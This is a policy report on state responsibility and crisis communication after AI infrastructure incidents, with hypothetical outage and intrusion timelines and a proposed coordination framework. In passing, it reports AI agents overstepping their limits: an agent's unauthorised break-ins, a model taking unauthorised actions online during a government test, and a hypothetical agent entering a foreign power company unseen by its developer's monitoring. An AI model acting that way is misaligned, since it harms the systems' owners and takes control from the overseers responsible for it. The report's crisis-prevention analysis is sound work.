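A state is not legally responsible for a company's conduct just because the company is based there. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of bodies that exercise governmental powers under its law, and of anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts treat most of these rules as customary law.

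The International Court of Justice set a demanding test of control in its Nicaragua judgment. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but the court held that it was not responsible for their violations of the law of war because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, and on the public evidence, the United States is not responsible for what OpenAI's agent did in Australia, even though OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon for other work. It would be responsible if the break-in had been carried out on official instructions.

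A government can also become legally responsible for a private act by endorsing it afterwards. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran had become responsible for the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by endorsing the students who carried it out. An official who boasted about a company's stray AI agent in an enemy's network would therefore be taking a legal risk as well as a political one.

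A British case comes closer to making a state responsible. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because the institute is part of the British government, the test was Britain's own conduct. A state is also responsible for its organs when they exceed their instructions, so Britain would probably struggle to disown what the model did, although no court has applied that rule to an AI agent. Britain would have broken international law only if the model's actions violated a duty it owed to another state. It could deny this more easily than most governments, because it doesn't accept sovereignty as a separate rule of international law.

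States have some duties even when the law does not treat a company's conduct as their own. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. If Washington knew that an American company's AI agent was inside a foreign power company's network and did nothing, the victim state could invoke that principle. Britain and Israel doubt that it is yet a binding rule for cyber operations.

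Politicians may assign responsibility more loosely than courts do. In 2021, after criminals shut down Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel supplier, President Biden said there was no evidence that Russia's government was involved, but that Russia had "some responsibility" to deal with them.

A government that misjudges which state is responsible for an incident and retaliates against the wrong one may itself break the law. Countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be illegal, are lawful only against the state responsible for the original wrong.

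### An unexplained outage during a standoff

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson's paper for the Brookings Institution, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A technical failure or a government's decision initiates the crisis. The AI-enabled system then acts, and its action causes harm. The harmed state responds by limiting the damage, fighting back or retaliating, which can start another round.

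Sisson wrote about military systems, but her phases also fit an incident at a company, except that the initiation might not involve any government. Other states see only the action and the effect, and have to infer the rest. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who replied to Sisson, points out that military and civilian networks may run the same AI software, which makes that inference harder.

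In a hypothetical case, an American company runs a large AI site in a small coastal state. The state's army rents part of the site, and a hostile neighbour's navy is exercising offshore.

| Hour | Phase | What happens | What is missing, and the guess that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initiation | A faulty software update takes half the site offline | Nothing is missing yet, but the engineers don't know the cause |
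| 1 | Action | The host's army loses software that sorts radar and satellite images | The army has no contact among the engineers, so officers guess that the neighbour has blinded them |
| 3 | Effect | Banks and an ambulance service lose their systems, and an unknown group claims responsibility online | No rule lets officials check the claim against company records, so they guess that it is genuine |
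| 5 | Response | The host sends up aircraft and asks Washington for help | No rule sets out which precautions suit an unexplained outage, so commanders guess how much is enough |
| 7 | Response | The neighbour sees the aircraft and disperses its missile launchers | It has no channel for denying involvement, so its leaders guess that the host staged the outage as a pretext |
| 12 | Response | The engineers suspect the update, but the company's lawyers want certainty before they tell anyone | No rule requires the company to share an unconfirmed cause, so both governments keep guessing |
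| 20 | Response | The company tells the host that the update was to blame | No outsider whom both sides trust can confirm this, so the neighbour guesses whether it is a cover story |

By hour 7 both armed forces are preparing for a fight, although nobody has attacked anyone. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua, describes the general danger that governments often take precautions before they understand a warning, and their opponents then react to the precautions. Phua suggests asking whether a response is visible, is reversible, creates commitments or narrows later options. The host could have switched its army's work to a backup without anyone outside noticing, but the neighbour was bound to see the aircraft.

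Real officers would probably do somewhat better than the ones in this sequence. An attacker that had blinded an army would normally exploit the advantage quickly, so each quiet hour would be evidence against an attack. The host would also have other ways to watch the neighbour's ships. But both points would help only if someone senior was still weighing the evidence at hour 7.

### An agent in a rival's power company

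In the second hypothetical case, an energy trader uses an American company's AI agent to collect electricity prices. The agent runs on rented machines in a neutral country.

| Hour | Phase | What happens | What is missing, and the guess that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initiation | The agent enters the computers of a power company in a state hostile to the United States | The developer's monitoring misses it, so nobody is guessing yet |
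| 9 | Action | The power company's staff find an intruder and trace it to the neutral country | They have no contact at the cloud provider, so they guess how far the intruder has got |
| 11 | Effect | To be safe, the staff disconnect some control systems, and 200,000 homes lose power for two hours | They cannot ask the developer what the agent did, so officials guess that it caused the blackout |
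| 14 | Effect | The rival's intelligence service recognises a model that American forces also use | No agreed marking separates commercial from military copies, so it guesses that this is a military operation |
| 16 | Response | The rival demands an explanation, and Washington denies involvement | No rule settles which agency must ask which company, so American officials guess that their denial is true |
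| 22 | Response | The rival's leaders consider disrupting an American power company in return | The two states have no agreed time for producing evidence, so the leaders guess whether the delay is a sign of guilt |
| 30 | Response | The developer finds the agent's records, but its customer objects to releasing them | No procedure covers giving such evidence to a hostile state, so the rival guesses what the Americans are holding back |

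This time the intrusion is real, but the power company's precaution caused the blackout. The American denial is correct, although the officials who issued it didn't know that. If they later discovered that another American agency had been in the same network, nobody would believe their next denial.

Under the rules on state responsibility, the United States would not be responsible for the agent's actions at any point in this sequence unless an official had directed them. The rival would probably be the first state to break international law if it disrupted an American power company.

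Thirty hours is optimistic for a search that took OpenAI weeks in the Medicare case, but a complaint from a victim speeds it up. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source just five days after Hugging Face announced its break-in.

### How likely is escalation?

War games give some support to the view that leaders would hold back. In *Cyber and Crisis Escalation*, Jacquelyn Schneider (2017) examined strategic games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Players representing the American government were reluctant to retaliate for cyberattacks. They were also reluctant to launch their own before conventional fighting began.

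*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a more controlled game with 580 players. Each team advised the leaders of a fictional state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team could hack the enemy's nuclear command systems and whether its own systems were vulnerable. Teams' overconfidence in their ability to hack the enemy was more dangerous than fear of being hacked, because it encouraged aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Fear of being hacked did not push teams towards using nuclear weapons first.

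In a third game, described in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts worked through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models played the same roles. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, which is a reason not to let a model recommend the response at hour 5.

None of these games tested an accidental intrusion by a company's agent, and their players face no real consequences for being bold or cautious. The historical record is better evidence. Hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015. The NotPetya malware caused roughly $10 billion in damage worldwide in 2017, and the Western governments that blamed Russia responded with sanctions and indictments rather than force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an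 American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and American forces reportedly disrupted Iranian computers instead.

The best-known exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. The two sides were already exchanging fire.

States have found it easier to hold back after cyberattacks because the damage is often reversible, and because a leader who isn't sure who was responsible has an excuse to wait. Those reasons would also apply to damage caused by a stray commercial AI agent. They are weaker in a standoff, when waiting may seem more dangerous than acting, and the bombing of data centres in 2026 has made a physical response easier to imagine.

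*Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026), citing CNN, reports that American forces prepared this spring to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after a chatbot used by the military misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, but the report shows that a mistaken output can lead to military preparations.

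Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that an AI system could start a war nobody wants. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) applies the older idea of catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately provokes a conflict between two nuclear powers. That third party has something to gain. The AI agents of 2026 were mostly trying to finish a test or a research task, so what they did is closer to past false alarms than to catalytic war.

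In 1983 sunlight set off a Soviet satellite warning of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. In 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews.

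## What would a crisis coordination framework have to cover?

A crisis coordination framework for AI infrastructure would have to connect the staff on duty at a cloud provider, even at night, with governments that might misread an outage or an intrusion. A warning helps only if it reaches the people who are about to act, and Norway's notice to Russia in 1995 didn't. Existing international channels connect leaders, navies, ministries and aid agencies, but not AI companies. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by the end of November neither country had announced that it was working.

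### Channels that already exist

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963 because telegrams had been too slow during the Cuban missile crisis. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador as saying that his embassy could only pray the telegraph company's messenger wouldn't stop along the way. The hotline carries text rather than speech, which gives each side time to translate accurately and think before replying. Operators test it every hour.

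Companies have no access to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments have used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that aircraft leaving an American carrier were only going to investigate. Ruhl cautions that the effect of hotlines is hard to measure, because most of the messages are secret and nobody can know what would have happened without them.

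The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for ships' captains rather than leaders. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal their intentions and to report collisions through naval attachés. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. Officers from both sides met regularly to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreement protects companies' ships but gives companies no role. It also relies on captains seeing what the other ship is doing, and there is no equivalent when an AI agent enters a foreign network.

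The nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, have a more routine job. Their staff, on duty around the clock, exchange standard notices, mostly about missile launches and arms control, so that neither side mistakes a test for an attack. In 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended the link to cyber incidents. They also set up a telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin and arranged exchanges between the two countries' computer emergency teams.

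The Obama administration reportedly first used the cyber link on 31 October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the coming election. It is unclear whether the warning had any effect. The missile notices have lasted better. In November 2024, despite the war in Ukraine, Russia gave the United States about 30 minutes' notice before firing a new missile at a Ukrainian city. The emergency teams deal with companies, but companies can't send notices through the centres directly.

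The UN's directory of cyber contact points, which opened in May 2024, covers far more countries. More than 100 governments have named diplomats or technical officials whom other governments can contact about a serious incident, and the UN periodically checks that they respond. Little is publicly known about how the directory performs in a real crisis. Participation is voluntary, and the directory lists no companies. Still, if the US government had passed OpenAI's message about the Medicare intrusion to Australia's contact, an official would probably have read it sooner than the staff checking the inbox for public tips did.

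Notification systems for humanitarian sites are closest to what a data centre would need, because private organisations use them during wars. An aid agency gives the location of a hospital or convoy, directly or through the UN, to the armed forces, which are supposed to avoid attacking it. These systems have sometimes failed badly. Médecins Sans Frontières had given American forces the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, before an American aircraft attacked it in October 2015 and killed 42 people. An American officer took the charity's call at 2:20 am, during the attack, but commanders didn't understand the mistake until 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing.

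In Syria, a UN inquiry found in 2020 that the government or its allies had very probably attacked several sites that the UN supported or had listed under its notification arrangement. Russia left the arrangement that June. Cloud providers aren't part of such arrangements, so a hospital can register its building but not normally the data centre that holds its records.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, runs secure channels for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, rehearsed responses to AI incidents with companies in 2024. An American developer can therefore probably reach its own government fairly quickly, but there is no established procedure for passing its information to a rival government.

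### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China already have a presidential hotline, set up in 1998, and a Defense Telephone Link from 2008. Karson and Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice, and that neither line has staff with the expertise to judge an AI incident.

US and Chinese officials discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, as part of trade talks, they held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

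In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised a channel for "SI incidents" and Beijing promised one for "AI incidents". The two terms probably mean the same thing, because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", but neither quoted passage defines an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

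In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries "are establishing" the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety, but doesn't mention the channel or any agreement on guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) does report a guardrails agreement, and says Washington had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chip exports was still unresolved.

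Holding the AI dialogue within trade talks is risky, because a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. Karson and Koh note that American officials may fear that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They argue that the best safeguard is for both governments to feel about equally threatened by AI accidents. They would put civilian agencies in charge, such as the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, each working with its country's AI specialists.

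In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled on a maritime agreement between the U.S. and Chinese militaries. It would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Industry representatives would sit in its subgroups, giving companies a role they don't have in the older channels.

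### Ten parts, before a war and during one

A crisis coordination framework for AI infrastructure needs more than a hotline. Some parts require a rival's cooperation, which usually ends when fighting starts, while others require only cooperation between a host state and a provider.

| Part | Before a war | Between enemies at war |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed triggers | Rivals can negotiate them | They survive only if negotiated earlier |
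| Contacts at all hours | Direct | Through a third state |
| Deadlines for notice | Workable | Workable between company and host, rarely between enemies |
| Shared evidence | Limited extracts | Rare, and only through a neutral expert |
| Statements of a site's status | Workable | Possible, but the enemy will doubt them |
| Restraint while checking facts | Workable for a few hours | Mostly unworkable, except over sites in neutral states |
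| Priorities for recovery | Workable | Workable, since the enemy has no veto |
| Roles of host and third states | Agreed in advance | More important than in peacetime |
| Inquiry afterwards | Joint | Separate until the fighting stops |
| Exercises | Joint | Only with allies and companies |

### Triggers and contacts

Karson and Koh would use their channel when malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They would exclude clearly hostile incidents already attributed to a state. This keeps accusations out of the channel, but it would also rule out Iran's drone strikes on Amazon. An ordinary power failure at a data centre might not qualify either, because no AI system had malfunctioned or behaved unexpectedly.

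For AI infrastructure, effects make better triggers than causes, since nobody knows the cause in the first hour. A framework could require notice in any of these cases:

- An armed force, hospital system, payment network or emergency service loses its computing for more than an hour.
- An AI agent enters a foreign government's systems, or those of a foreign power, water or telephone company.
- An explosion, fire or armed attack damages a data centre that serves several countries.
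- Someone steals the files of a leading AI model.

The one-hour threshold is a guess, and exercises should test it. If it is too low, duty officers will get so many notices that they stop reading them carefully.

Each government needs a desk staffed day and night, and each large provider or developer needs a duty officer. Big cloud companies already have engineers on duty at all hours, but those engineers usually lack permission to tell an outsider that something is wrong before the lawyers have approved the wording. The framework should give the duty officer that permission in writing and protect the company from liability for an honest first report that turns out to be mistaken.

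Small providers can't afford this service, so the duty could start with companies that host emergency services or armed forces, or whose models can carry out cyberattacks.

### Deadlines and evidence

Existing reporting rules are too slow for a standoff. The EU's AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of these reports as early warning for market regulators, who look for harmful patterns across products. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). California requires developers of leading models to report critical safety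 incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

In the imagined outage near a hostile navy, two armed forces were preparing to fight by hour 7, so notice would have to come quickly. A workable rule might require the company to send a first notice within an hour of its staff detecting the effect, an update every six hours and a provisional explanation within three days. The first notice would give only the time, the services affected, what the company had ruled out and how sure it was. The company could report that the cause was unknown, which would be far better than saying nothing.

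Evidence is harder to share than a warning. Logs, the records that computers keep of what happened on them, can reveal customers' data, security flaws and military work. A company can protect this information by first giving a neutral party only a fingerprint of each record, a short string of characters computed by a program called a hash function. Changing one letter of a record produces a completely different fingerprint. Days later, the company can disclose the few records that matter, and the neutral party can check that they match the original fingerprints. The company should add a random number to each record before hashing it, so that a rival can't work out short records by testing guesses against the fingerprints.

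This method shows that nobody has altered the records since the company handed over the fingerprints, but not that the records were accurate or complete to begin with. An expert whom both sides accept would still have to inspect some of the machines.

Preserving evidence can also delay repairs. According to RSM, a consulting firm, the EU rules require providers to keep their logs and avoid altering a system before they notify the authorities. But a hospital waiting for its records needs engineers to alter the system immediately. The framework should let engineers copy the affected disks, if that takes minutes rather than hours, and then start repairs.

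### Stating a site's status and holding back

A provider that reports a damaged building should be able to say whether armed forces use it. The possible answers should include "yes," "no," and "not known," because the provider often won't know. Certificates of civilian use would make a "no" more credible.

During a war, a state won't tell its enemy which building holds its targeting software. It might still name the buildings that hold none, if the parties agree not to treat silence about the rest as evidence of military use.

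Of the framework's parts, governments will like restraint least. A realistic promise of restraint would last a few hours and cover specific actions, such as moving missile launchers or disrupting the other side's networks in retaliation. It would end at once if the other side attacked or broke its own commitments, and it would leave the right of self-defence intact. A promise to do nothing until the facts are clear would be reckless, since a clever attacker could keep them unclear for weeks.

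Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who replied to Sisson, wants crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a genuine failure from a hostile act. That would make a short pause more useful, because both sides could use the time to check which had occurred.

### Recovery and the host state

After a large outage, customers compete for the provider's spare machines. Without an agreed order, the provider may first serve its biggest clients, or those easiest to restore. The United States has had a priority scheme for telephone and data lines since 1988. Organisations register important lines in advance, and carriers must restore those first. A cloud version could put emergency calls and hospitals first, then water and payments. Armed forces should pay for their own reserve capacity, so that they don't take priority over hospitals.

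In the Gulf, spare machines were in short supply, and data laws also kept some banks from moving their systems abroad. A host state can prepare an emergency waiver that lets named banks and hospitals run their systems abroad for a limited period, such as 30 days.

The host state and the owner's home government should normally receive the first notice at the same time, since either may have to decide how to respond. If an agent or an attacker is working from rented machines in another country, that country has to preserve the records on them. UNIDIR wants states and companies to settle their roles in assessing and reducing risks, and it would be sensible to settle their emergency roles at the same time.

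Third states matter most when enemies have stopped talking to each other. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. After an American strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, Swiss diplomats carried messages between Washington and Tehran.

The Black Sea grain deal of 2022 is an even better precedent, because it involved commercial shipping. Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN officials at a centre in Istanbul arranged safe passage for merchant ships and inspected their cargoes while the war continued. Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the day after the signing, but ships still carried almost 33 million tonnes of food before Russia withdrew in July 2023. Russia took part partly because it hoped the deal would help its own fertiliser and grain exports. A similar arrangement for data centres would have to offer each side something comparable,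 perhaps safety for its own sites.

### Inquiry and exercises

Air accident investigations are a good model for the inquiry. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and the countries where it was registered, operated, designed and built may send representatives. The aim is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, and investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days. For a data centre, the host country could lead, with representatives from the countries of the owner, the AI developer and the worst-hit customers.

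The model fails when the country leading the investigation is responsible for the incident. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, and denied it for three days. Iran then led the investigation, and Ukraine and Canada rejected its findings. A framework for AI infrastructure should let another state take over the investigation when the host country or its enemy is a plausible culprit.

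Regular exercises would show whether the framework works. Crisis Group, a research organisation that works to prevent wars, suggests that expanded American and Chinese defence talks could include joint crisis simulations. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". An unannounced test message sent at night on a public holiday would be cheaper than a simulation and probably just as instructive. Companies have to take part, because governments rehearsing alone will assume that the provider answers promptly and knows what happened.

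### One outage over 72 hours

In the outage imagined earlier, a faulty update hits an American company's site while a hostile neighbour's navy exercises offshore. This time, the host country, the neighbour, the United States and the company had agreed on a framework a year before, and a neutral state passes messages between them.

| Hour | What happens | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half the site goes offline | The cause |
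| 1 | The company's duty officer tells the host and Washington that the cause is unknown and that there is no fire or break-in. The army switches its radar software to a backup | Whether this is a cyberattack |
| 2 | The host tells the neighbour about the outage, accuses nobody and offers a six-hour pause in new military movements. The neighbour accepts. The company gives the neutral state fingerprints of its logs | Whether the neighbour is sincere |
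| 3 | The ambulance service and hospitals get the first spare machines. An unknown group claims responsibility online | Whether the claim is genuine |
| 5 | The company reports that the claim names systems that never failed | Whether someone else attacked |
| 8 | Both states extend the pause by 12 hours | The cause |
| 12 | Engineers suspect the update. The company says so and marks it as unconfirmed | Whether the update explains everything |
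| 20 | Engineers reproduce the fault on a test machine, and the company confirms it | Whether the neighbour will believe the company |
| 30 | A neutral expert checks a few disclosed records against the fingerprints | Whether the company withheld other records |
| 48 | Payments are working again, and the armed forces return to routine | Why the company's tests missed the fault |
| 72 | The parties receive a short statement of the facts, and the host opens an inquiry | How to prevent a repeat |

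With the framework, the host hears eight hours earlier that the engineers suspect the update, and the neighbour learns of the outage before it sees any aircraft. The engineers don't find the fault any faster. In both versions they suspect the update at hour 12, and the company is sure by hour 20. If Washington and Beijing had relied on their defence link, a call requested when the site failed could not have taken place until hour 48.

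Suppose the neighbour had hacked the site. It would gladly accept the pause, because its ships would have six hours to prepare even if they stayed where they were. The host could limit the damage because its army had a working backup. Without a backup, the host should offer a much shorter pause or none, since its commanders couldn't watch the ships well enough to know whether the neighbour was keeping its word.

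If the two states were already at war, the company would still notify the host at hour 1 and hospitals would still get the first machines at hour 3. But the pause would almost certainly not happen, and the neighbour might try to exploit the outage.

### What if nobody answers?

Hotlines between the United States and China have often failed in crises. China did not answer calls on the presidential line after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001, according to Karson and Koh. It also left the defence link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. The defence link has worked at times, and Ruhl writes that American officials reportedly used it in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who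 feared a surprise attack.

A government may choose not to communicate during a crisis. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese leaders at times valued uncertainty in a crisis because they thought it made up for China's relative weakness. A commentary in China-US Focus criticises Washington for focusing on managing a crisis after it starts, while China wants the United States to avoid provoking one. Crisis Group likewise finds that the two sides have unequal interests in reducing risk. In Beijing's view, a reliable hotline could make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast, where it would rather they didn't operate.

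AI accidents are somewhat easier to discuss, because either country could be the victim and neither has to apologise for its military patrols. Written notices also help, since one country can deliver them even if the other doesn't answer the phone. If civilian agencies run the channel, it may stay open when the armed forces stop talking. But the two countries are most likely to stop using the channel in a crisis over Taiwan, when misunderstanding an outage would be most dangerous.

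### Can anyone trust the messages?

Companies have their own reasons to shape what they report. A provider's contracts may excuse outages caused by an attack, while its insurance may not cover them. Its executives will also worry about the share price and lawsuits. The framework should therefore have companies report what they observed before they explain the cause, and let the host inspect the original records. It should penalize companies that lie or stay silent, but not those that make mistakes in early reports, because otherwise lawyers will again advise them to wait.

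A rival can exploit even accurate evidence. A description of how an agent broke into a power company could help someone repeat the attack, and an enemy that learns an army has lost its radar software knows when to strike. The first notice to a rival should therefore cover civilian effects and leave out technical details and military losses. These omissions weaken the notice, because the rival may suspect that the most important facts are missing. The problem has no good solution between enemies at war, and armies will mostly keep quiet about what happened.

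Governments can also use a channel to lie. In 1962 a Soviet intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov, privately assured the Kennedy administration that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive, while nuclear missiles were on their way there. A state could similarly claim that its own cyberattack was an accident caused by a stray AI agent. With modern AI, someone else could also fake the message. Colin Kahl, in his reply to Sisson, proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to simulate each other's communications and agree on ways to verify voices and texts.

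Verification can prove who sent a message but not that it is true. Officers should treat a notice as one piece of evidence and compare it with what their own sensors and engineers report. Kennedy's officials did something similar in 1962, when spy-plane photographs exposed the missiles in Cuba that Soviet officials had lied about. Less than a year later, the two governments agreed to install the hotline.
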